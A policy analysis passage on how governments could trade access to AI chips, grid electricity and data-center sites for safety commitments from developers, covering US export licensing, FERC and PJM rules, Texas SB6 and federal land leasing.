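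All the forecasts of shortage depend on demand, which is the hardest part to predict. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could have produced about 6 billion tokens a second for requests of 25,000 tokens each, a moderate length for AI agents. It estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to capacity rises about 2.9-fold each year. Demand would then overtake capacity in less than five months if it started at the top of the estimated range, but would take more than three years if it started at the bottom.

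The calculation leaves out the chips that provide the other 60% or so of the world's AI computing power. Including them would delay the crossing. It also assumes that developers use all the Blackwell chips to serve customers, and the crossing would come sooner if they used some to train new models. For requests of 128,000 tokens, Epoch AI estimates capacity at only 500 million tokens a second, so developers that run agents on very long tasks could run short first.

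Demand could also fall short of expectations. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for CSIS, Howell (2026) warns that today's investment in memory could lead to overcapacity. Memory manufacturers have often built too much during a shortage and then had to cut prices when the new factories opened. Wei fears overcapacity at TSMC too. If AI demand slows around 2028, when the new factories are due to open, chips could become plentiful within a year or two, and a government that had planned to trade access to them for safety commitments would have much less to offer.

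## Chips: what governments can withhold and what they have obtained

Shortages of wafers and memory are limiting many developers in 2026. The US government decides which foreign buyers may have American accelerators, and it has used that power to obtain money, investment and promises about security. It has no comparable power over an American developer that builds in the United States.

### How an export license works

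The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues export licenses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Whether a shipment of accelerators needs a license depends on how powerful the chips are, where they are going and who owns the buyer.

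BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest rules cover Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China. They also cover companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places, wherever the chips are going (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a Chinese company can't avoid the rules by having its chips sent to a subsidiary in Singapore.

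The exporter applies for a license, and officials review the application under a policy announced in advance. The policy may be a presumption of denial, which means they will almost always refuse, or case-by-case review, which means they weigh each application and can approve it. Switching from presumption of denial to case-by-case review costs the government almost nothing and can be worth billions of dollars to a seller, so most of the bargaining has been over which policy applies.

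### How US rules reach chips made in Taiwan

US export controls cover Nvidia's chips even if they go from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to a buyer in Asia without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. For advanced AI chips, the rule applies to shipments to any country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

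BIS can also use the rule against particular customers. When it put two Chinese groups developing advanced chips on its Entity List of restricted foreign parties, foundries needed a license to deliver chips made for those groups, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Factories must also check their customers. A foundry or packaging company must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-center chip unless it can show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS reduced the number of ways to rebut that presumption for chips from designers in countries subject to a license requirement.

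### Why a data center in Texas needs no license

A developer that buys GPUs for a data center in Texas isn't exporting, reexporting or transferring anything abroad, so BIS has no authority over the purchase. The same GPUs would need a license if Nvidia sent them to Saudi Arabia.

An American developer can come under the licensing system when it builds overseas. OpenAI's Stargate project, for example, includes a data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Nvidia needs a license to send chips there. In principle, the US government could ask OpenAI for a safety commitment in return for the license.

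How much the US government could ask of a developer in return for a chip export license depends on what the UAE offers that the United States doesn't. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a large data center takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the UAE, excluding any delay from the war in Iran, and 24 months in the United States. A three-month delay costs a 100 MW American data center about $178 million, so a two-month delay would cost roughly $120 million, or $1.2 billion per gigawatt. If speed were the UAE's only advantage, a developer would give up no more than that for the license. The UAE would be worth much more to a developer that couldn't get power at home.

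BIS has chosen not to use even this limited power in some countries. In November 2026, it began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted companies with an American headquarters or parent as long as the exporter reports the shipments.

The US government has leverage over chips for American data centers because it can tax them as imports. Carnegie estimates that a 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan would cost a 100 MW data center $172 million over its life if sellers passed on 60% of the tariff. An exemption would then be worth about $1.7 billion per gigawatt. Officials could offer one in return for safety testing, if trade law allowed it.

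### Could the Defense Production Act fill the gap?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to giving the government power over who gets chips within the United States. Title I lets the president require companies to fill orders needed for national defense before any others, and allocate materials "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for that purpose. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the act only to collect information. The act's use isn't confined to weapons, since Presidents Trump and Biden both used it to speed up medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

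Suppose the president told Nvidia to deliver 100,000 GPUs to a developer that had accepted outside safety testing, ahead of one that had refused. The GPUs would provide about 0.25 GW of computing capacity, which would rent for about $2.5 billion a year at Patel's price. If both developers had power and buildings waiting, each would have a strong reason to accept the testing.

The act has limits that make such a scheme hard to defend in court. The president may not use it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. He must also find that defense needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the normal market. AI chips are scarce and the military wants them, but it would be hard to show that the military can't get enough unless the government rations everyone else's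 supply. Safety testing would also have to count as a defense purpose.

The act could change who gets Nvidia's chips but not how many are made, because an order to Nvidia doesn't bind TSMC in Taiwan or the memory makers in South Korea. The act could plausibly support priority deliveries to developers doing defense work, with security conditions attached. Rationing accelerators across the industry in return for safety commitments would be a much bigger step.

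### What Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan could withhold

Every frontier developer depends on suppliers in a few other countries. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, and TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips.

Some refusals to export would take effect much faster than others. South Korea has two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC adds this memory only about eight weeks before an accelerator ships, so deliveries could start to fall within a few months if South Korea stopped exports, depending on stocks. A Taiwanese refusal would also take effect within months, and sooner if it covered finished chips.

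A Dutch refusal to export EUV machines would take effect slowly, because the machines already in factories would keep running. At Patel's ratio of three and a half EUV machines per gigawatt, each machine ASML withheld would reduce future chip output by nearly 0.3 GW a year. Japan makes key inputs such as manufacturing equipment and wafers. Its leverage over each product depends on how quickly chipmakers could find another supplier.

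None of the four has made its exports depend on safety commitments from AI developers. Many allied countries have coordinated with Washington on export controls aimed mainly at China. South Korea hosted an international AI safety summit in 2024, but the promises made there did not depend on access to Korean memory chips.

The reasons are probably economic and strategic. A government that blocked exports would first hurt its own leading companies and encourage their customers to find other suppliers. TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers also use American technology, so Washington could retaliate, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support.

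These governments may also have more urgent things to ask for. South Korea makes much of the world's AI memory, but Carnegie lists it among the allies with no major AI computing cluster known to be operating. It would have good reason to ask for chips or investment before asking for safety tests at OpenAI.

### What Washington asked for in return

The US government has made or proposed several trades involving access to chips:

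| Measure | Scarce item | Main conditions | What they concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Large clusters outside the US and its closest allies | Safeguards at approved data centers | Mostly security |
| Licenses for Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Nvidia and Cerebras accelerators | Reported matching investment in the US | Investment |
| H20 sales to China, August 2025 | Accelerators designed to comply with earlier controls | 15% of revenue | Money |
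| H200 sales to China, January 2026 | More powerful accelerators | 25% charge, customer screening, no delay to US orders | Money, security and US supply |
| Draft global rule, withdrawn in March 2026 | Accelerators for any foreign country | Government approval and disclosure for larger clusters | Security |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Accelerators in foreign data centers | A license to serve Chinese companies at scale | Security |

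**The diffusion rule** came closest to trading chips for safety. BIS issued it on January 15, 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency. It divided the world into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia remained cut off. Most other countries fell in between.

The rule offered access to the best American models and large clusters of chips to those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations," in the words of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) updated its Validated End User program for data centers so that approved operators could get chips more easily. BIS says it also put export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule's stated aim was to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors, which suggests that its conditions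 dealt mainly with theft and diversion, and less with whether the models themselves were safe.

The trade never took place, because the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the rule, that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies and allied governments had protested. Emerson had predicted that the weaker parties in a relationship would join forces in this way.

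BIS took another 18 months to formally repeal the rule. Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office whether the press release announcing the decision counted as a rule, which could have given Congress a vote on it, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The delay created uncertainty about an older license requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China, which the diffusion rule had moved to a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied, and BIS did not confirm that it did until May 2026. Exporters may have shipped hundreds of thousands of chips to these companies in the meantime, according to an industry source cited by Quartz (2026), though nobody has published a reliable count.

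**The Gulf licenses** give the US government unusually strong leverage. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have plenty of energy and capital, so chips are probably what limits their AI plans, and they can't buy Nvidia's without American approval. According to Tom's Hardware, licenses for Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip designer, reportedly required the buyers to invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States for every dollar they spent at home.

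Tom's Hardware describes such terms as effectively doubling the buyers' costs, which overstates the price because a Gulf fund that invests in an American data center owns an asset that should earn a return. The buyers were still willing to accept a large demand.

The reported condition for the licenses was investment, though they may also include security terms that haven't been made public. The US government could have asked for other conditions. In July 2025, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended pairing Gulf data centers with security measures and with safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking the United States in computing power.

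Early in 2026, the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to every country. Projects with more than 1,000 chips would probably have had to get prior approval from the US government and disclose sensitive details such as the data center's purpose, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The department withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

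### Selling H20s and H200s to China

The deals over chip sales to China were the most openly financial. The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip there. That December, President Trump announced he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%, according to Pillsbury.

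The terms appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exporters that certify, among other things, that:

- the exports will not delay any of the exporter's orders from American customers
- the chips will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users
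- shipments of the product to China will total no more than half of those to American customers
- the buyer will screen its own customers to keep out prohibited users
- an independent American laboratory will check the chips in the United States before export

The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan have to pass through the US first, where the government collects its 25% as an import tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains this arrangement.

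Several of these conditions address scarcity by giving American customers priority over Chinese ones. This helps American developers waiting for chips, and the government asked them for nothing in return. The protection is incomplete, because the rule's summary of its conditions mentions factory capacity but not the high-bandwidth memory that H200s also use up. The exporter also has to certify only that its own orders won't be late, so another company's orders could still be delayed.

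None of the conditions requires a Chinese developer to test its models or report on their risks. Customer screening is a security measure meant to keep the chips from prohibited users.

### Beijing can refuse the chips too

A chip sale to China now needs approval from both Washington and Beijing. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but deliveries were still negligible in July 2026 (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first significant shipments arrived in August, after Beijing began issuing import licenses case by case.

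Beijing let in only some of the Nvidia H200 chips that the United States had licensed. The licenses were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Many ended up in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

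By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Running them all would take about 765 MW, not counting cooling, if their servers drew as much power as those with the closely related H100. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000 H200s.

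Nvidia then stopped shipping chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, said on November 17 that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the previous quarter and had no current plans to send more. She did not explain why. At 25%, those sales would have brought the US government about $600 million.

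The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the estimated stockpile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, they would have cost $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. Nvidia may have recorded many of the sales in other quarters or not yet recorded them, or the stockpile estimate may be too high.

Beijing wants to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Chinese technology companies want American chips, but their government is restricting imports to create demand for Chinese ones. This weakens Washington's position, since an American export license is worth little to a company whose own government won't let it import the chips. Beijing could also use import licenses to demand safety commitments from Chinese developers, but its reported reasons for the restrictions concern industrial independence.

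### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies can rent accelerators in other countries instead of owning them. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to stop this with a new rule, set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers after receiving the chips.

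The threshold is a total of 12 million TPP, in one data center or several linked ones. That equals about 760 H200s, which draw around a megawatt before cooling, so a Chinese developer could not rent anything close to a frontier cluster without a license. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose social media posts, is exempt. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold must get a license within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

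BIS also warned governments that if they tolerate evasion, it may restrict imports from their countries, require more licenses or downgrade their status under American export controls. The rule uses access to chips to obtain a security commitment from data center owners and, indirectly, from the countries that host them. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from training and running advanced models on American chips, and its conditions do not address how safely anyone else develops AI.

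### "Chips for Peace"

O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, proposed a different use of the same power. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing nuclear technology. Member states would make three commitments:

- to regulate frontier AI within their borders according to common safety standards
- to share the benefits of AI, especially with countries that would otherwise get little from it
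- to prevent non-members from undermining the agreement, including through export controls on chips and cloud computing

An international body would set the standards, and each state would write them into its own law. Inspectors from the body and experts from other member states would check compliance. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. Benefit-sharing, such as cheap access to models, computing time or cash, would compensate members for the cost of regulation.

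The plan would bind American developers only through American law, so Congress or a regulator would have to impose safety standards at home before Washington could credibly demand them abroad. If the United States later failed to comply, its allies would have to threaten to withhold memory or EUV machines, which they have shown no wish to do. The diffusion rule also offered chips in return for safeguards, but it placed most of the obligations on foreign buyers.

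Expulsion would also be less effective against a country that already had its chips, since they keep working for years. O'Keefe warns of a version of this problem, in which a state could take shared assets and then leave the agreement. Offering computing time in another member's data center would reduce the risk, because the host could cut it off at once. O'Keefe also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to verify compliance at an acceptable cost, and that governments may be lenient with their own leading companies.

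The Carnegie Endowment's 2026 proposal for a coalition of democracies is less demanding. Members would speed up each other's infrastructure investments, research AI safety and security together, and agree on standards for transparency and incident reporting. This should be easier to negotiate, but the proposal relies mainly on shared interests, so a member that fell short on safety would have less to lose.

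### Ball's objection

Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that controlling computing power is a way to deny AI to adversaries but a poor basis for governing it at home. Even abroad, he expects the controls to lose their effect over time. Export controls lead to smuggling, which leads to wider controls. Within about two years, American policy went from restricting a narrow range of chips for China to regulating chips in every country. The controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, and they will stop working once it succeeds.

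Events in 2026 fit the first part of this argument well. BIS extended its controls to rented computing power and five more countries after people had found ways to get chips around the old rules. Beijing's treatment of the H200 fits the second part, although China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls.

Ball thinks it would be "senseless" to limit computing power at home, because the country wants more of it. Governments could instead build monitoring into the chips to detect misuse, but he warns that this would create a security weakness in every frontier accelerator and might let the government spy on all the computing done with them.

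His argument about limiting supply is weaker during a shortage. If the government made Nvidia refuse one developer, another would buy the chips, and the country would have as much computing power as before. When chips are plentiful, a refusal would leave some unsold, but the threat would also give the government less leverage. His warning about monitoring doesn't apply to conditions set at the time of sale, such as a requirement to test models or secure their weights. The more serious obstacle is that the government has no routine legal power to impose such conditions.

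Ball does support one domestic trade, in which large data centers would get easier federal permits if they met strict cybersecurity requirements. He calls this "eminently achievable".

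## Electricity: what governments can withhold and what they have obtained

A developer building in the United States can buy GPUs without a license but needs permission to connect them to the grid or to power them with gas burned on site. Several public bodies and private companies share that decision. The law limits each to certain concerns, such as cost, reliability or pollution, and none regulates how a developer trains or tests its models.

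### Who decides in the United States

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power sales and interstate transmission, while states regulate sales to final customers. A large data center usually involves both FERC and the state, because it buys power from a local utility that brings it in over the transmission system.

| Body | What it decides | What it can refuse or require |
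|---|---|---|
| FERC | Terms of interstate transmission | Can reject or replace a grid operator's rules |
| Grid operators, such as PJM | How to run the regional grid and its markets | Can propose rules to FERC; have no clear right to turn a customer away |
| State utility commissions | Retail prices and terms | Can require deposits, long contracts and minimum payments |
| Utilities | Individual connections and contracts | Can make a customer wait for upgrades, but generally must serve it |
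| State and local air agencies | Permits for turbines and generators | Can refuse a permit or require pollution controls |

In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC claims exclusive control over the studies that determine which transmission upgrades a large customer needs, because the cost of those upgrades ends up in transmission rates. It leaves states to decide the terms of retail sales, which companies may make them, and where to allow construction. States also decide how to divide retail costs among customers, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026).

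Texas has more control over electricity than most states. FERC has no authority over wholesale sales within ERCOT's region, so the Public Utility Commission of Texas oversees both transmission and connections there. In PJM's region, a governor who wanted to set conditions for a data center would share authority with FERC and depend on studies by PJM and the local utility.

### Why utilities can't favor safer developers

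A utility usually has a monopoly in its territory. In return, it must serve every customer there who accepts the approved rates and terms. Federal law similarly requires the terms of transmission to be just and reasonable and not "unduly discriminatory or preferential".

The word "unduly" allows a utility to treat customers differently for reasons connected with electricity. Suppose two developers each ask for 500 MW near the same substation. If one agrees to use less power on the few mornings a year when the grid is most strained, the utility may need fewer upgrades to serve it and can reasonably connect it sooner. But if the only difference is that one lets outsiders test its models, both place the same demands on the grid. If the utility made the developer that refused testing wait longer, that developer could complain to regulators and would probably win.

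Regulators have little freedom to add safety to the list of acceptable reasons. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups asked FERC's predecessor to prohibit job discrimination by the companies it regulated. The Supreme Court held that the commission's duty to serve the "public interest" didn't give it a general mandate to improve society. It could consider discrimination only where it affected matters such as rates, for example if a company tried to charge customers for the cost of losing a discrimination suit. A promise to test AI models for biological risks has even less to do with electricity rates than job discrimination does.

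Some security conditions could pass this test. An attacker who took over the controls of a gigawatt data center could destabilize the grid by switching the center's demand on and off, so regulators could probably require the owner to protect those controls. A requirement to protect model weights would be much harder to justify.

In November 2026, PJM proposed an acceptable kind of condition, that data centers stay connected to the grid through routine disturbances. This condition is unrelated to what their chips are computing. On July 22, data centers drawing nearly 3.9 GW had switched to their own generators after such a disturbance, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). The sudden drop in demand affected the grid's voltage and frequency.

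A legislature could go further and make safety testing a condition of electric service for data centers above a certain size, as long as the condition did not conflict with federal law. The duty to serve would then apply only to developers that met the condition.

### Can a grid operator turn a data center away?

In November 2025, PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM could refuse large customers it couldn't serve reliably. FERC rejected the complaint on March 23, 2026. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) reports that FERC found the monitor had not shown that the lack of this authority made PJM's rules unlawful. Reliability standards require PJM to identify shortages of generating capacity but not to fix them.

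Consumer advocates from five states backed the monitor, arguing that without the power to refuse, PJM's review of new connections was little more than a formality. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed that PJM had no way to slow the growth in demand, but opposed "rationing" connections and wanted PJM to add supply faster. Two environmental groups objected that the request was vague and would intrude on the states' authority. New Jersey's utility regulator thought leaving the matter to the states wouldn't be enough, because a data center in one state can raise costs in others.

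PJM tried a milder approach, proposing to cut power first to large customers that had not brought new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). FERC did this even though a customer's new generation clearly matters to the grid, so a rule based on how a customer tests its AI models would have a much smaller chance of approval.

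PJM also has little direct contact with its largest new users. It keeps no queue for them and relies on utilities to report the demand they expect, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026).

### What governments asked for in return for power

Governments have still struck or proposed several bargains over electricity. None of them includes a commitment about the safety of AI models.

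| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What the government gets or seeks |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6, June 2025 | In force, with detailed rules following in stages | Money, information and flexibility |
| FERC's orders to six grid operators, June 2026 | Proposals from November await FERC's decision | Money and flexibility |
| Backstop power purchase in PJM's region | Delayed, and possibly much smaller | New supply, paid for by those who need it |
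| Ratepayer Protection Pledge, March 2026 | Voluntary | Money and new supply |
| xAI's Memphis air permit, July 2025 | Due to expire in January 2027 | Pollution controls |
| Chinese provincial discounts, reported in 2025 | Local schemes | Purchases of Chinese chips |

### Texas Senate Bill 6

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* is the clearest example of a law that makes access to a grid conditional. It mainly covers new customers of 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for a connection study, prove that they control their site, and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. The law also requires the state commission to ensure that they contribute to the utility's cost of connecting them.

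The law is best known for its emergency provisions. Large customers that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power when ERCOT orders rolling blackouts. Before ordering blackouts, ERCOT can have large customers switch to their backup generators or reduce their use. The law also creates a program that pays large customers to cut their demand.

This flexibility should cost a developer little. Dylan Patel puts the rent for a gigawatt data center at $10 billion a year, so shutting one down for 0.25% of the year, about 22 hours, would lose up to $25 million. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a year's delay costs about $5 billion per gigawatt, so a developer should accept the cuts if doing so gets it connected even a few weeks sooner. Companies may still object if they can't predict when the cuts will come, or if their own contracts promise customers uninterrupted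 service.

The state commission has had to turn the law into detailed rules. In March 2026 it published a draft of the main connection rule, which would impose "substantial financial obligations and disclosure requirements" (Greenberg Traurig, *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*). The law firm Lloyd Gosselink expected the rule to be in place by July (*Now What?*). In June the commission also approved ERCOT's plan to study applications in batches, announcing the decision on June 18 (PUCT 2026).

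Texas can also withhold grid power altogether, as the governor did by freezing new data center connections. The state has used that control to protect other customers from blackouts and unpaid bills.

### FERC's proceeding on large customers

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider a national rule for connecting customers of 20 MW or more to the grid. His proposal would have standardized connection studies and charged large customers the full cost of the transmission upgrades they needed, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Many in the industry doubted that FERC had the authority, because it had historically not regulated such connections.

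On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered each of the six grid operators under its jurisdiction to defend its rules or propose better ones within 60 days, with a possible extension of 90 days. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the order stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

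FERC wanted large customers to pay a minimum amount tied to the megawatts they requested, so that other customers wouldn't pay for unused upgrades. It also wanted new services for large customers willing to limit their electricity use. SPP, the grid operator for the central states, already had such a service, which lets a large customer connect early if it accepts interruptions for up to seven years.

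The orders imposed no requirements on individual data centers, and FERC told grid operators to avoid disrupting deals that developers had already made or nearly finished. FERC said this would give investors certainty. It also means that any new condition would not apply to most of the sites that developers will open over the next few years.

Five grid operators have since proposed changes (Sonal Patel, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC with Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, 2026). PJM's plan, filed on November 16, would study new power plants and large customers together and cut the expected time for the interconnection process from two years to one. Applicants would have to show earlier that they were ready to build, and states would get clearer figures for billing data centers (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). PJM asked for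 a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027.

The year saved would be worth a great deal to a developer waiting only for a study, but much less to one also waiting for a transformer. In return, PJM is asking for money and proof of readiness, which serious developers can easily provide.

### Who pays for PJM's missing power plants

In January 2026, the White House and the governors of all 13 states in PJM's region called on PJM to buy new generating capacity with 15-year price guarantees. They wanted the cost to fall on utilities serving new data centers, and so in effect on the data centers themselves, unless the data centers had secured their own new capacity or agreed to power interruptions.

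FERC approved only part of PJM's plan for the purchase because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase in September, according to *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026). The Energy Department then urged PJM to track whether each project opened, shrank or disappeared, so that PJM could charge the customers responsible for new plants, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026).

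Analysts at the bank Jefferies estimated that the purchase could fall from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). Like the grid queues, the earlier forecasts may have overstated real demand.

### The 2026 pledges to pay for power

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the power their data centers need and to pay for the grid upgrades. They also promised to pay for power and equipment provided for them even if they didn't use it. Anthropic had made a similar promise in February.

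The pledge is voluntary. It becomes enforceable only if a company signs a contract with a utility, or if a state commission writes the terms into utility rates, as Ohio's commission did before the pledge existed.

Companies don't seem to have resisted the White House much. Microsoft had already said in January that it would pay its own way, and companies had good reason to calm local anger over electricity bills. They could also afford it. In Epoch AI's cost model, even a 50% increase in the energy bill would raise the yearly cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity by only 3.5%.

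Five of the seven signatories had also signed the voluntary safety commitments of 2023. The administration was therefore dealing with many of the companies it would need for a bargain over AI safety, at a time when several were short of power, but it asked them to protect household electricity bills.

### What on-site generation changes

A developer with its own gas turbines can start without waiting for a grid connection, which limits what a utility or state commission can demand. But a large site then needs a gas pipeline, because a gigawatt of turbines running continuously burns more than 200 million cubic feet of gas a day. FERC must approve new interstate pipelines, and state agencies oversee many of the shorter ones. Oracle's trouble in New Mexico showed that losing a pipeline route can delay a project by years.

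The developer also generally needs an air permit under the Clean Air Act before starting construction on a large new source of pollution. The permitting agency has up to a year to decide once the application is complete. It can require better pollution controls, or refuse the permit if the plant would make the air too dirty, but it has no authority to ask about AI models.

Buying power from a plant next door can require further approvals. In Texas, when a large customer seeks such an arrangement with an existing power plant, the grid operator, ERCOT, has up to 120 days to study the effect on the grid. The state commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, with or without conditions, or reject it, according to a rule published by the Texas Secretary of State. Elsewhere, state laws that give utilities exclusive territories may prevent an independent plant from selling to a data center,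 according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI's first large data center shows how weak a permit requirement can be in practice. The company began running gas turbines in Memphis in 2024 without an air permit. Local officials accepted that the turbines were temporary equipment, exempt for up to 364 days. In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal nonprofit, published aerial images showing 35 turbines on the site and argued that they had needed permits from the start.

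The Shelby County Health Department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. The permit limited their emissions and required pollution controls, but by then xAI had been training models at the site for about a year.

The possible fines were less than the value of starting early. Federal law allows penalties of up to about $124,000 a day for each violation. Even if a court had counted each of the 35 turbines as a separate violation and imposed the maximum, the fines would have been about $4.3 million a day. The data center's 100,000 GPUs would have rented for about $7 million a day at $2.90 an hour each, the rate Cheah expected for large clusters. An order to switch off the turbines would have been a much stronger threat.

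The federal government had more direct leverage in Memphis. It owns the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies power to the city's utility. TVA's board had to approve xAI's request for 150 MW because it exceeded 100 MW, and did so in November 2024. By then, the turbines had made xAI less vulnerable to a refusal, though the company still wanted the connection.

For its second data center, xAI placed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators also treated them as temporary and let xAI start running them without a permit. A developer can choose between air regulators, much as it chooses between utilities, if it has gas and a site in both places.

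### China's discounts for domestic chips

Chinese local governments have used electricity discounts to encourage data centers to use domestic chips. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering to cut power bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. Data centers using foreign chips, such as Nvidia's, did not qualify.

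The discount addressed technology companies' complaints about the higher electricity bills that came with Chinese chips, which reportedly needed 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to do the same work. With the 50% discount, a data center using Chinese chips would pay 65% to 75% as much for electricity as one doing the same work on H20s at full price.

The provinces offered cheaper power and did not threaten to cut anyone off. An American state could offer a similar discount to developers that accepted outside safety testing. If the state paid for the discount from its own budget, the utility could charge every customer the approved rate and avoid the problem of undue discrimination.

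Such a discount would secure only modest commitments. At Epoch AI's prices, a one-gigawatt data center uses about $600 million of electricity a year, so halving the bill would save $300 million, or 3% of Dylan Patel's figure for annual rent. That might pay for reporting and outside tests, but it would not persuade a developer to delay a model it expected to earn billions.

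## Sites: what governments can withhold and what they have obtained

Unlike a utility, a landlord can favor a developer for testing its models. A government that leases out its own land can choose its tenants and set conditions in the lease, within the limits of the law that authorizes the lease. Governments also regulate building on private land, so they can refuse a developer permission to use a site it already has. American governments have tried both approaches since the start of 2025, and for six months federal policy tied access to public land to the security and testing of AI models.

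### President Biden's terms for federal land

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites they could lease for frontier data centers, and to announce the winning bidders by June 30. The target was to start construction by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

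Bidders had to describe the AI training they planned to do at the site and how they would keep it secure. The winners' leases were to include these conditions, among others:

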